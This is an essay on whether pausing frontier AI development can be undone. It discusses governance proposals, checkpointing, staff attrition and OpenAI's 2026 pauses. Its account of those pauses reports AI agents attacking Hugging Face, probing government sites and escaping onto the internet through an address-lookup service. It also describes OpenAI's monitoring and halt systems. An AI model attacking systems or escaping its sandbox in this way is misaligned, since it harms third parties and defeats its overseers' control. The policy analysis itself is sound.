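# Hidden irreversibilities of pausing a frontier AI development program

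## The premise that a pause can be undone

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate halt to training or developing the most capable AI models, meant to end once some condition is met. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could endanger humanity, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory stopped, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Some developers have since taken up the idea. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the world would benefit from having the option to pause, and that the company expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. OpenAI twice halted some of its training in 2026, for no more than about two weeks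 each time.

Much of the appeal of a pause rests on the belief that the work can start again afterwards. If it can, a mistaken pause wastes some time but does little other harm, and the people in charge can reasonably order one on weak evidence. Ordering a pause is a much more serious decision if it can wreck the program.

### What a pause would stop

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Thousands of specialized chips run examples through the model for weeks or months, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can continue. Inference means running a trained model to do work, such as answering a question or writing code. A developer can stop training and keep earning income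 from customers who pay for inference.

A frontier AI program consists of the people, computers, money and methods an organization uses to build models at the limit of current ability. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Developers do many small training runs around each large one, to test settings or track down faults. They also use their models to help build the next ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase, though people remained much better at choosing goals. A pause that also barred a developer from using its own models would take away a good part of its engineering capacity.

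A checkpoint preserves the state of one run. No saved file does the same for the staff, the supply contracts or the funding.

### The argument from reversibility

The argument under test has four steps:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people hold copies that nobody can recall.
2. A developer that has halted a training run can resume it.
3. A group should demand broader agreement for a step that it cannot take back than for one that it can.
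4. So a body that governs AI development should need fewer votes to halt work than to release a model.

This argument is sensible because the group can still correct a mistaken halt but may be unable to correct a mistaken release. However, being able to resume a training run may not mean being able to resume a whole program. The claim about resuming concerns a training run, while the conclusion concerns "work", which may mean everything a frontier program does.

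*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the closest published statement of the argument. It plans for a single project under the US government to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The plan gives a board of technical experts authority over the riskiest steps. It suggests simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones that may be irreversible. Any member of the technical staff could initially halt a run without a vote, through a designated colleague, but would have to justify the halt to increasingly senior people the longer it lasted. The US president could also order a halt alone. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the technical process of pausing a single run "uncomplicated".

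Starting again is harder under this plan. Hastings-Woodhouse gives resuming training after a pause as an example of a decision that would need a supermajority, and the technical teams would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe to continue. This caution makes sense because somebody stopped the run over a suspected danger, and resuming would bring that danger back. But the supermajority rule would also let a minority of the board keep a run stopped indefinitely, even though engineers could restart it quickly.

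Hastings-Woodhouse models such halts partly on Toyota's production lines, where anyone on the line may pull a cable to stop it. The comparison suits a single training run well. When a car line stops, the workers stay at their stations and the parts stay in their bins, so production resumes as soon as someone fixes the fault. There is no guarantee that a frontier program could resume as readily after a year's pause.

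Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most concrete voting rules for a joint lab, a single AI development project that several states own and govern. Forethought, a research organization, models its lab on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Member states vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States holds 52 percent of the votes. Deploying a model or releasing its weights is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty does not list halting a run among the major decisions, so by implication a simple majority would settle it. The United States could then order or block a halt alone, but it would need partners with almost 15 percent of the votes to approve a release. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches at the data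 centers, to guard against the United States seizing the project.

These thresholds are structured as the reversibility argument recommends, but Forethought instead defends them on the grounds that they allow quick decisions, make the United States more willing to join, and check American power where it matters most. Forethought touches on reversibility only indirectly, when it says it would accept an earlier arrival of AGI in exchange for more control over its development, "including the ability to stop and start". This wording assumes that a stopped project can be restarted.

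In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause when one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead calls this the most developed pause proposal. It sets no voting thresholds, but it can make resuming harder than pausing, because one failed set of tests is enough to stop everybody and resuming might require a model to pass harder and more varied tests. Depending on the version of the scheme, each developer, the developers together, an auditor or a regulator decides whether to resume. Alaga and Schuett discuss costs, including revenue losses that could reach billions of dollars, but mainly as reasons why developers might refuse to take part.

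The argument that halting should need fewer votes because a halt is reversible appears in none of these proposals for a joint lab or coordinated pausing, but people can apply it to any of them.

### Kinds of pause

Whether a pause can be undone depends heavily on the kind of pause. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 review of a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, found that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. The table lists the kinds of pause the review distinguishes alongside those in the proposals above.

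| Pause | What stops | For how long | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency halt (Hastings-Woodhouse) | One training run | Hours at first, longer with senior approval | One national project |
| Treaty-drafting pause (Forethought) | Frontier development | One month | The United States |
| Simple pause (the 2023 open letter) | Training runs | Six months | All laboratories |
| Test-triggered pause (Alaga and Schuett) | The failed model and similar ones | Until the models meet a safety threshold | All participating developers |
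| Surgical pause (*Pause For Thought*) | Frontier development, just before it turns dangerous | Slightly less than the lead over rivals | One leading developer or several |
| Regulatory pause (*Pause For Thought*) | Frontier models | Until a regulator is in place | Developers in participating countries |
| Total stop (*Pause For Thought*) | Frontier models | Possibly decades | Every country, if possible |

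Even a pause with a clear target can leave its scope open. Alaga and Schuett want developers to stop four things: developing the models concerned, deploying them, giving access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. They are less certain whether developers should also stop doing the research. This matters a great deal for reversibility, because a team that can't run experiments gets out of practice and has little reason to stay together.

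The length of a pause also affects how much there is to undo. Most participants in the debate thought that companies needed more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway, according to *Pause For Thought*. If they were right, a six-month ban on big runs would have interrupted very little, which would have made it easy to undo but also limited what it achieved. In a surgical pause, by contrast, a developer two years ahead of its rivals would wait until just before its models became dangerous, then deliberately use up its lead by stopping for slightly under two years to do safety research.

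A pause can be unilateral, where one developer or country halts while its rivals continue, or joint, where all the leading developers stop at the same time. Anthropic points out that a single laboratory could pause unilaterally right away, but that the main effect would be to change which developer is in front. A joint pause requires well-resourced laboratories in several countries to accept the same conditions and check on one another, and somebody has to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges. Felstead warns that a US court could treat a formal pausing agreement between competitors as an illegal restriction of output, a problem that would largely disappear if a statute ordered the pause. A joint pause protects each participant's position better than a unilateral one does, but participants can no longer decide on their own when to restart.

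### Three questions about reversibility

Because there are so many kinds of pause, three narrow questions are more useful than simply asking whether a pause can be undone. Once the program has permission to resume, how long does it need to get back to where it stood? How much does that cost? What can the program never regain, however much it spends? The time and money together are the restart cost, and what the program can never regain is the permanent loss.

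Restart time is counted from the end of the pause, because the delay during the pause is what the people who ordered it wanted. It also matters whether "where it stood" means the program's own earlier level or its place among competitors. Suppose a developer pauses alone for six months and then needs three more to recover its old level, while a rival that was eight months behind keeps working. By the time the developer is back at its old level, the rival is a month ahead.

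Five losses could make a restart slow, expensive or incomplete. Staff may take other jobs during the pause and not return. Those who remain may lose some of their skill, and methods that nobody fully wrote down may be forgotten. Chips and data centers may lose value while they sit idle, or pass to other users. Investors and governments may withdraw their money or commit it elsewhere. Rivals who keep working may catch up.

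Not everyone who calls for a pause would regret these losses. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* reviewed, Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which the reviewer thought might gain a few decades. David Manheim, another participant, encountered a sizeable group that wanted, for safety reasons, to return AI to its state before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. For people with such aims, it is a benefit when a team scatters or a data center is sold, because the halt is then more likely to last.

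Even supporters of a short pause have some reason to welcome a slow restart. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers might keep improving their methods while large training runs are off limits, and that these improvements would combine into a sudden jump in ability once the pause ended. *Pause For Thought* describes a similar jump from chips that improve in the meantime. A program that needs months to rebuild its teams would be less able to make such a jump. But a pause for safety research needs many of the people who would leave if the teams dispersed, and according to *Pause For Thought*, that research goes better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on. Treating dispersal as a drawback therefore assumes that the work should resume.

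## Stopping and restarting a training run

The claim that a pause can be undone is strongest for a single training run. Developers routinely stop and restart runs, mostly because hardware breaks, and their software makes this almost automatic.

### What a checkpoint contains

To continue a run exactly where it stopped, engineers need more than the model's weights. A full checkpoint holds four things:

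1. The weights as they stood at the moment of saving.
2. The state of the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors on each batch of examples into changes to the weights.
3. The step count, the settings that depend on it and the state of the random-number generators. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.
4. The position in the training data, so that the run neither repeats examples nor skips them.

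The optimizer state is usually the largest part. Many developers use a version of Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight. The first average, m, follows the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly. The second average, v, follows the square of the gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, each step is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m ÷ √v

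Optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. They use these averages to move weights with consistent gradients more than weights with erratic ones. A run restarted from the weights alone has to rebuild both averages from scratch, and the model may get worse for a while before it improves. Outsiders who download a model's published weights can therefore train it further but can't resume the original run exactly.

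Storing all this is cheap. At four bytes for each weight and each average, a model with 405 billion weights has a checkpoint of about 4.9 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

To resume a run, the cluster's software reserves working machines and starts the training program on each of them. Every chip loads its share of the weights and averages. If the number of chips has changed, modern software can redivide these among them. The program then restores the counters, finds its place in the data and processes the next batch. The chips have to repeat any training done after the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every hour, a sudden failure sets the run back half an hour on average, plus the time it takes to find the fault and reload. A planned stop loses less time, because operators can save a checkpoint just before it.

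### How often runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Operators had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance or changes to the settings. Most of the other 419 came from faulty or suspect hardware. Only three stops required significant manual work, and the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

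Engineers also stop runs to repair them. When Google trained its largest PaLM model in 2022, the model's errors suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data and resumed training.

All of these runs restarted in the same surroundings they had left. Restoring those surroundings is harder in reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code, so developers confine the model to a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The checkpoint does not include the sandboxes, graders or network connections, so a developer that decides its sandboxes are unsafe can reload the model but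 may have nowhere to train it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI was in that position for much of the summer of 2026. It paused in response to a July cyberattack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; signs in August that a forthcoming model called Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities; and an agent's escape onto the internet on September 20.

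OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In late July, OpenAI also began a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release.

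OpenAI tightened the restrictions again on August 7. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By August 18 the two-week pause was over, but the largest planned RL run and many other jobs were still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

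After the escape on September 20, OpenAI imposed a broader pause, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It disclosed the pause on September 25 and, as Kahn reported, promised not to lift it until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system for other gaps. RL training and internal use of the models resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

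During this pause, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

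| What stopped | Start | Restart | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or reach the internet | Just after July 20 | Job by job | Varied by job |
| RL on the latest models intended for release | Late July | By mid-August | Two weeks |
| The largest RL run | No date given | August 28 | At most 39 days after the attack's discovery |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date given | After September 1 | Unknown |
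| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | 11 days |

It is unclear whether OpenAI interrupted the largest run or only delayed its start. On August 18, the company described the run as "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but two weeks later the company wrote that it had "restarted" the run. If engineers had partly trained the model and then reloaded it, this is the longest resumption in the sequence. Otherwise, it shows only that a developer can begin a run late.

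### What the pauses cost

The delays in the table overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the time lost. OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release but did not say by how long. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra probably shouldn't count as an effect of pausing, because the model failed its tests and might have failed them even if training had never stopped. Shelving it was also easy to reverse, since OpenAI could keep the weights and release the model later if it found a way to fix the model's behavior.

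Rebuilding the research environments took more work than stopping the runs. OpenAI had to put untrusted code in stronger sandboxes, separate the riskier jobs from the internet, remove shared services that an agent might exploit, and reduce accounts' default access. It then had to move jobs into the new environments, starting with safety and alignment research. On August 18, four weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack, a significant number of jobs still had not moved.

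OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much money, staff time or computing this took, or how many jobs were affected, so "great cost" could mean anything from a few weeks of a security team's time to a large part of the research budget.

It is also unclear how much of this cost is due to the pauses. OpenAI needed safer sandboxes after the attack whether or not it stopped training. By stopping, it avoided running dangerous models in weak sandboxes while the engineers worked. Most of the cost therefore came from meeting the condition for restarting, and little came from recovering anything that had decayed during the halt. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts, from August 18 and September 1, mentions a run that lost progress or a team that had to relearn its work.

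Still, the program as a whole resumed more slowly than the main runs. The two-week pause ended by about August 14 at the latest, but some experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. This further delay of at least two and a half weeks was longer than the pause itself. A governing body that votes to end a pause should expect a similar delay if it attaches new security requirements, because different parts of the program will meet them at different times.

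Some burdens continue after everything has restarted. OpenAI now monitors RL training and evaluations that involve tools for all models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it monitors every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at each token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger systems that use more compute. On August 18, OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely between jobs. The company will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

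The 20 percent applies only to monitored inference, which is part of OpenAI's total computing. But RL uses a lot of inference, because the model has to produce the attempts that the grader scores. Suppose a run has a fixed number of chips and uses half its computing for monitored inference. The same training then takes 1.1 times as much computing, so the run does about 9 percent less training in the same time. If all of its computing were monitored inference, it would do about 17 percent less.

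OpenAI can make up for this by buying more chips, so the monitoring is an ongoing expense and not a permanent loss. As with the new sandboxes, the company might have chosen to take on that expense without pausing. Extra chips can't make up for the ban on internet access during frontier training, because some tasks need live web pages.

### Whether the first pause made the second easier

One argument for pausing early is that it makes later pauses easier. People learn how to stop, build tools they can reuse, and find out that the organization survives. If this is right, even a pause that proves unnecessary has some value as practice.

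OpenAI had already had some practice at pausing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it discovered the Hugging Face attack, describes an earlier and smaller halt. Staff had been trying out a model built for long tasks, and OpenAI withdrew access after the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after writing new tests and adding monitoring. The summer's pauses followed the same pattern on a larger scale.

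They also left OpenAI with better ways to stop. Under the August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November, a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now treats pausing as normal. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

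The September pause covered more than the two-week RL pause did and was a few days shorter. That fits the argument, but there are only two cases, and the second problem was much smaller. In September, an agent had found that it could message a public chatbot through a service that looks up internet addresses, so OpenAI had one gap to close. In July and August, it had to redesign its research environments. The later pause might have been just as short without any practice.

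A second pause would also have been less necessary if the first had worked better. Kahn concluded from the new escape that the August security measures were insufficient. OpenAI had practised stopping, repairing and restarting, but it restarted with a security flaw still unfixed.

Experience with pauses may even make restarting harder. On September 28, in the middle of the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. This resembles the safety case that Hastings-Woodhouse would require after a halt, and writing one takes time. By contrast, half an hour of unresolved doubt is now enough to stop a job under OpenAI's rules. Each incident also gives the company a reason to expand what the safety documentation must cover.

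A pause can also reduce support for later ones. If people decide afterwards that it was needless, or that it mainly helped competitors, they may resist the next one. The Covid-19 lockdowns arguably taught governments how to impose such measures but also made many people less willing to tolerate them. OpenAI's pauses hardly test this worry, because the company chose them itself after incidents that were plainly its own. Its example also did not persuade the US government to order a wider slowdown. Condon quotes President Trump saying, days after the September escape, that the country would not be "putting on brakes". A pause that an outside body ordered on weaker evidence would better test whether pausing increases or reduces support for future pauses.

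### Weeks compared with a year

OpenAI's pauses were too short to reveal losses that build up slowly. If a program loses 2 percent of something valuable during each month of a halt, it will have lost less than 1 percent after 11 days, which nobody would notice, and about 22 percent after a year. Other losses happen all at once on a certain date, such as when a supply contract expires or investors have to decide whether to put in more money. A short pause may not include such a date.

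OpenAI's engineers were also busy rebuilding sandboxes, and its researchers were running smaller experiments to learn how the models behaved. Both groups stayed in practice and had an obvious reason to come to work. The restrictions applied to research and internal use, so customers could keep paying for the models already on sale. A year-long halt to all frontier development would leave many of the engineers and researchers without their usual work, even if the developer kept paying them. OpenAI's experience is therefore most useful for understanding pauses in which a team stops one activity to fix it, and is of very little use for understanding pauses in which the team stops altogether.

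OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting, judged whether it had met them, and could restart the same day. In a joint pause, it would have had to wait for the other participants.

The checkpoint would survive a year-long pause if someone maintained the files. To resume the run, engineers would also need the training program that wrote them, or a way to convert them for newer software and chips. A developer that had continued its research during the pause would probably prefer to start a new run with better methods. If the research had stopped too, the old checkpoint might still be the best starting point available, but the developer would need people who remembered how the run had behaved and what they had planned to try next.

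## Staff who leave during a pause

A developer can store its checkpoints indefinitely, but its researchers are free to leave. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

A pause affects capability researchers, who work on making models more able, the most. They lose the work they came to do and may also lose money. Much of their pay is equity, a stake in the company whose value depends partly on models it has yet to build. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year, $300,000 in cash and the rest in shares. If a year-long pause cuts the expected value of the shares by 40 percent, the researcher's pay falls to $720,000. A rival that hasn't paused could offer $1 million, a 39 percent raise, and the chance to keep training models.

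Equity normally encourages staff to stay because it vests gradually, meaning they must stay for a set time before they own the shares. Someone who leaves early gives up less if the shares are worth less.

### The employee-incentives argument

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, argues that the fear of losing staff could give laboratories a strong incentive not to pause. If a pause began overnight, managers would have to move many senior people into other roles, and some employees would have little to do or would lose their jobs. Frontier capability researchers would suffer most. They tend to have high status and long service, so they could rally their colleagues against the decision, and their inside knowledge would speed up any competitor that hired them. A laboratory that paused anyway would keep losing people to laboratories that were still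 developing frontier AI.

Staff moves to rivals could also defeat the purpose of the pause. A laboratory that stops at a dangerous point wants as few others as possible to reach that point, since any of them might fail to stop. Researchers who join a rival help it get there sooner. Their departure also slows the paused laboratory's restart, which further reduces its lead.

The post's writer admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how the labs govern themselves, and assumes they have basically no plans for a pause. One commenter objected that Anthropic's safety policy at the time committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. The argument also relies heavily on one event, the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023.

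### The OpenAI letter and the bidding for researchers

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a new research unit to run, and the signers wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Altman returned within five days, most of the directors left, and the staff stayed.

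The episode shows how quickly a laboratory's staff can organize when a rich company is ready to hire all of them. It is weaker evidence of how many would leave over a pause, because the signers were defending a popular leader whom the board had removed with little explanation, and they never had to carry out their threat. Some also stood to lose money, since the firing endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A pause that threatened the value of employees' shares might provoke a similar reaction, especially if an outside body ordered it over the objections of the company's leaders.

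If the staff had been resisting a pause, their threat to leave might have been enough to end it. OpenAI would then have kept its staff but failed to stop development, which is a different problem from a pause that can't be undone.

Competition for researchers became much fiercer in 2025. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta, denied receiving one. That summer Meta hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI. It also hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, with a pay package that the New York Times put at about $250 million over four years.

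During that contest, OpenAI planned to give most of its staff a week off to recover from long hours. According to Wired, one of its leaders warned them that Meta would use the break to press them for quick decisions. A year without frontier work would give rivals much more opportunity to recruit staff.

Some staff who leave a developer later return. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped found the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. A developer that loses people during a pause can sometimes rehire them by outbidding their new employers, so a departure may make restarting harder without being a permanent loss.

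### How fast a team shrinks

If a share h of the staff leaves each month and nobody replaces them, the share remaining after t months is about e^(−ht). If each person decides independently, the chance that a team of five is still intact is about e^(−ht) to the fifth power, or e^(−5ht).

| Length of pause | Staff left at 2% a month | Team of five intact at 2% | Staff left at 6% a month | Team of five intact at 6% |
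|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 74% | 84% | 41% |
| 6 months | 89% | 55% | 70% | 17% |
| 12 months | 79% | 30% | 49% | 3% |
| 24 months | 62% | 9% | 24% | Under 0.1% |

The lower rate is close to normal. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its hires for at least two years and OpenAI kept 67 percent, which implies monthly losses of about 0.9 and 1.7 percent. OpenAI might lose nearly a fifth of its staff in an ordinary year without anyone worrying about the program, because it hires others who learn on the job. A paused program has trouble attracting recruits and has little frontier work to train them on, so it can shrink by a fifth in a year even if the pause itself drives almost nobody away.

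Six percent a month is a guess at the rate of departures when rivals are bidding hard for staff. A rate that high would probably not last, since the people most willing to move would leave first. But the formula weights all departures equally, while competitors choose whom to approach, and losing the person who designed a training run may set a team back further than losing several others.

The team figures are based on the assumption that people leave independently, but often they don't. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned immediately after Sutskever announced he was leaving (Fortune, 2024). A later Fortune article (2024) described a run of resignations among the company's AGI safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of that group, suspected that they all believed OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. Tech Brew's *One exit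 after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week of February 2026, for varying reasons.

When people tend to stay or leave together, a team is more likely both to remain whole and to lose everyone. At the 2 percent rate, each person has a 79 percent chance of staying for a year. If the five members decide independently, the team has a 30 percent chance of remaining whole and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing everyone. If they all stay or all leave together, those chances rise to 79 percent and 21 percent. The average number of people who leave is the same in both cases. For a restart, though, losing one member from each of five teams is much less serious than losing one whole team, because the remaining members can teach a newcomer what the team knows.

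A rival may also hire the team as a group that already works well together. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI at the end of 2024, and then to Meta about half a year later.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show which attrition rate is realistic, and any staff they unsettled might have taken months to find another job.

The departures that made news around that time did not happen because the pause had left staff idle. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three accused it of putting corporate interests above safety. They had helped investigate the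 Hugging Face attack, and they published a letter disputing the allegations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). That attack had led to OpenAI's first pause.

### Ways to keep people

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests that laboratories warn their staff early. A company could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen, and tell all staff if a pause looks likely within a year. The warning would give people time to adjust, but also time to look for another job. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, another forum post, proposes telling each new recruit that the company's default plan is to pause at some point, and that their equity might then lose much of its value. People who couldn't accept this would presumably not join, so fewer employees would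 feel betrayed when the pause came.

The first post also recommends a reorganization plan that managers keep up to date, so that few people are left without a role. In the comments, the discussion extended this to giving every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if development stops. One participant pointed out that the right projects would depend on what had caused the pause, and doubted that a large company could redirect its workforce within days or weeks. Many firms did so when Covid-19 arrived, but they stood to lose much of their business if they didn't.

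Another commenter thought this too pessimistic. Software companies reorganize often, and the staff who keep servers running or clean data can do much the same work whatever the models are for. Only the researchers would need new projects, and good researchers probably have safety ideas they have never had time to pursue. A third participant thought the outcome would depend on how much safety work the laboratory already did. A laboratory that devoted tens of percent of its people and resources to safety could gradually move the rest into that work, but one with a tiny safety team would have too little to build on.

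Safety research won't suit all staff. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes letting staff keep working on narrow AI, such as systems that predict protein structures or drive cars, and on products built with existing models. That would bring in some revenue and keep many of their skills in use. But the closer the work comes to frontier development, the harder it is to tell whether the developer has paused.

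For people who don't want a new role, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests paid leave, for several years if necessary. At $1 million each in cash, keeping 500 researchers on leave would cost $500 million a year. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using a similar arrangement, paying some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. Leave keeps researchers away from rivals, but it also lets their skills fade. One commenter doubted that paid leave would hold back the wider industry for long. The commenter argued that researchers are scarce mainly because only a few thousand people have ever had access to large clusters, and that tens of thousands more would learn the work if companies gave them the chance. If so, paid leave would help a paused developer mainly by keeping its own team together.

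Commenters also wanted laboratories to pay staff mainly in money that would hold its value through a pause, and to buy back shares that staff already own. Staff would then have much less financial reason to oppose a pause. It could also make leaving easier, because people paid entirely in cash have no unvested shares to lose. A cash bonus paid only to staff still employed when work resumes would avoid that problem, if they believed that the company would have the money and that work would resume.

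The commenter who doubted the value of paid leave also objected that AI may come to replace the researchers. A paused laboratory would then need fewer of them back, and its rivals could advance without hiring them. But as long as people remain better than AI at choosing what to work on, the senior researchers rivals want most are also the ones a restarting program would find hardest to replace.

### People who leave because work continues

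In 2026 several researchers left for the opposite reason. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Stanciuc (2026) described Hubinger's reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

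Coxon had earlier moved from OpenAI to Anthropic but this time decided to leave the industry, AFP reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of Coxon's shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon still held OpenAI equity, but the resignation suggests that money does not decide every departure.

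David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches. Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training when it needs to slow down. Its two pauses had evidently not reassured Robinson, who objected to the practice of releasing models and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described the resignation as part of a "growing chorus" of warnings from employees.

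Days later the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging those who care most about safety to leave.

For people like these, a serious pause would be a reason to stay. An estimate of the staff lost to a pause should therefore subtract those who would have resigned if development had continued. There have been too few resignations to estimate that number, and the two groups do different work. A pause mainly risks driving away capability researchers, whom a developer needs when it restarts, while carrying on drives away some of the people who would do the safety research during a pause and judge whether it should end. If enough of them follow Bengio's advice before a pause begins, the pause will achieve less and may take longer to meet its conditions for restarting.

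### When all the leading developers pause

A joint pause removes most competing offers. Meta could still pay an OpenAI researcher more, but it would have no frontier training run to offer, and its shares might have fallen too. Researchers could still go to developers outside the agreement, trading firms, chip designers, robotics companies and universities.

Suppose that 6 percent of a laboratory's staff would leave each month during a unilateral pause, 4 percent for rivals and 2 percent for elsewhere. If a joint pause stopped every move to a rival and changed nothing else, 79 percent of staff would remain after a year instead of 49 percent. In practice, some of those who would have joined a rival will leave anyway. If a quarter of them go to other industries, 3 percent of staff leave each month and 70 percent remain after a year.

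Staff who leave the field may be harder to rehire than those who join a competitor. A researcher who works at a competitor during a unilateral pause stays in practice and might later return, as Zoph and Metz did. Someone who spends two years at a trading firm does no frontier work in that time and may have settled into another career.

Participants might still poach one another's staff to be stronger when the pause ends. Antitrust law prevents them from simply agreeing not to. The US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and other technology companies in 2010 over promises not to approach one another's employees, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a workers' lawsuit. Legislation that ordered a joint pause could exempt such promises, but it would then hold down researchers' pay while keeping them from the work they do best.

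## Know-how that fades when work stops

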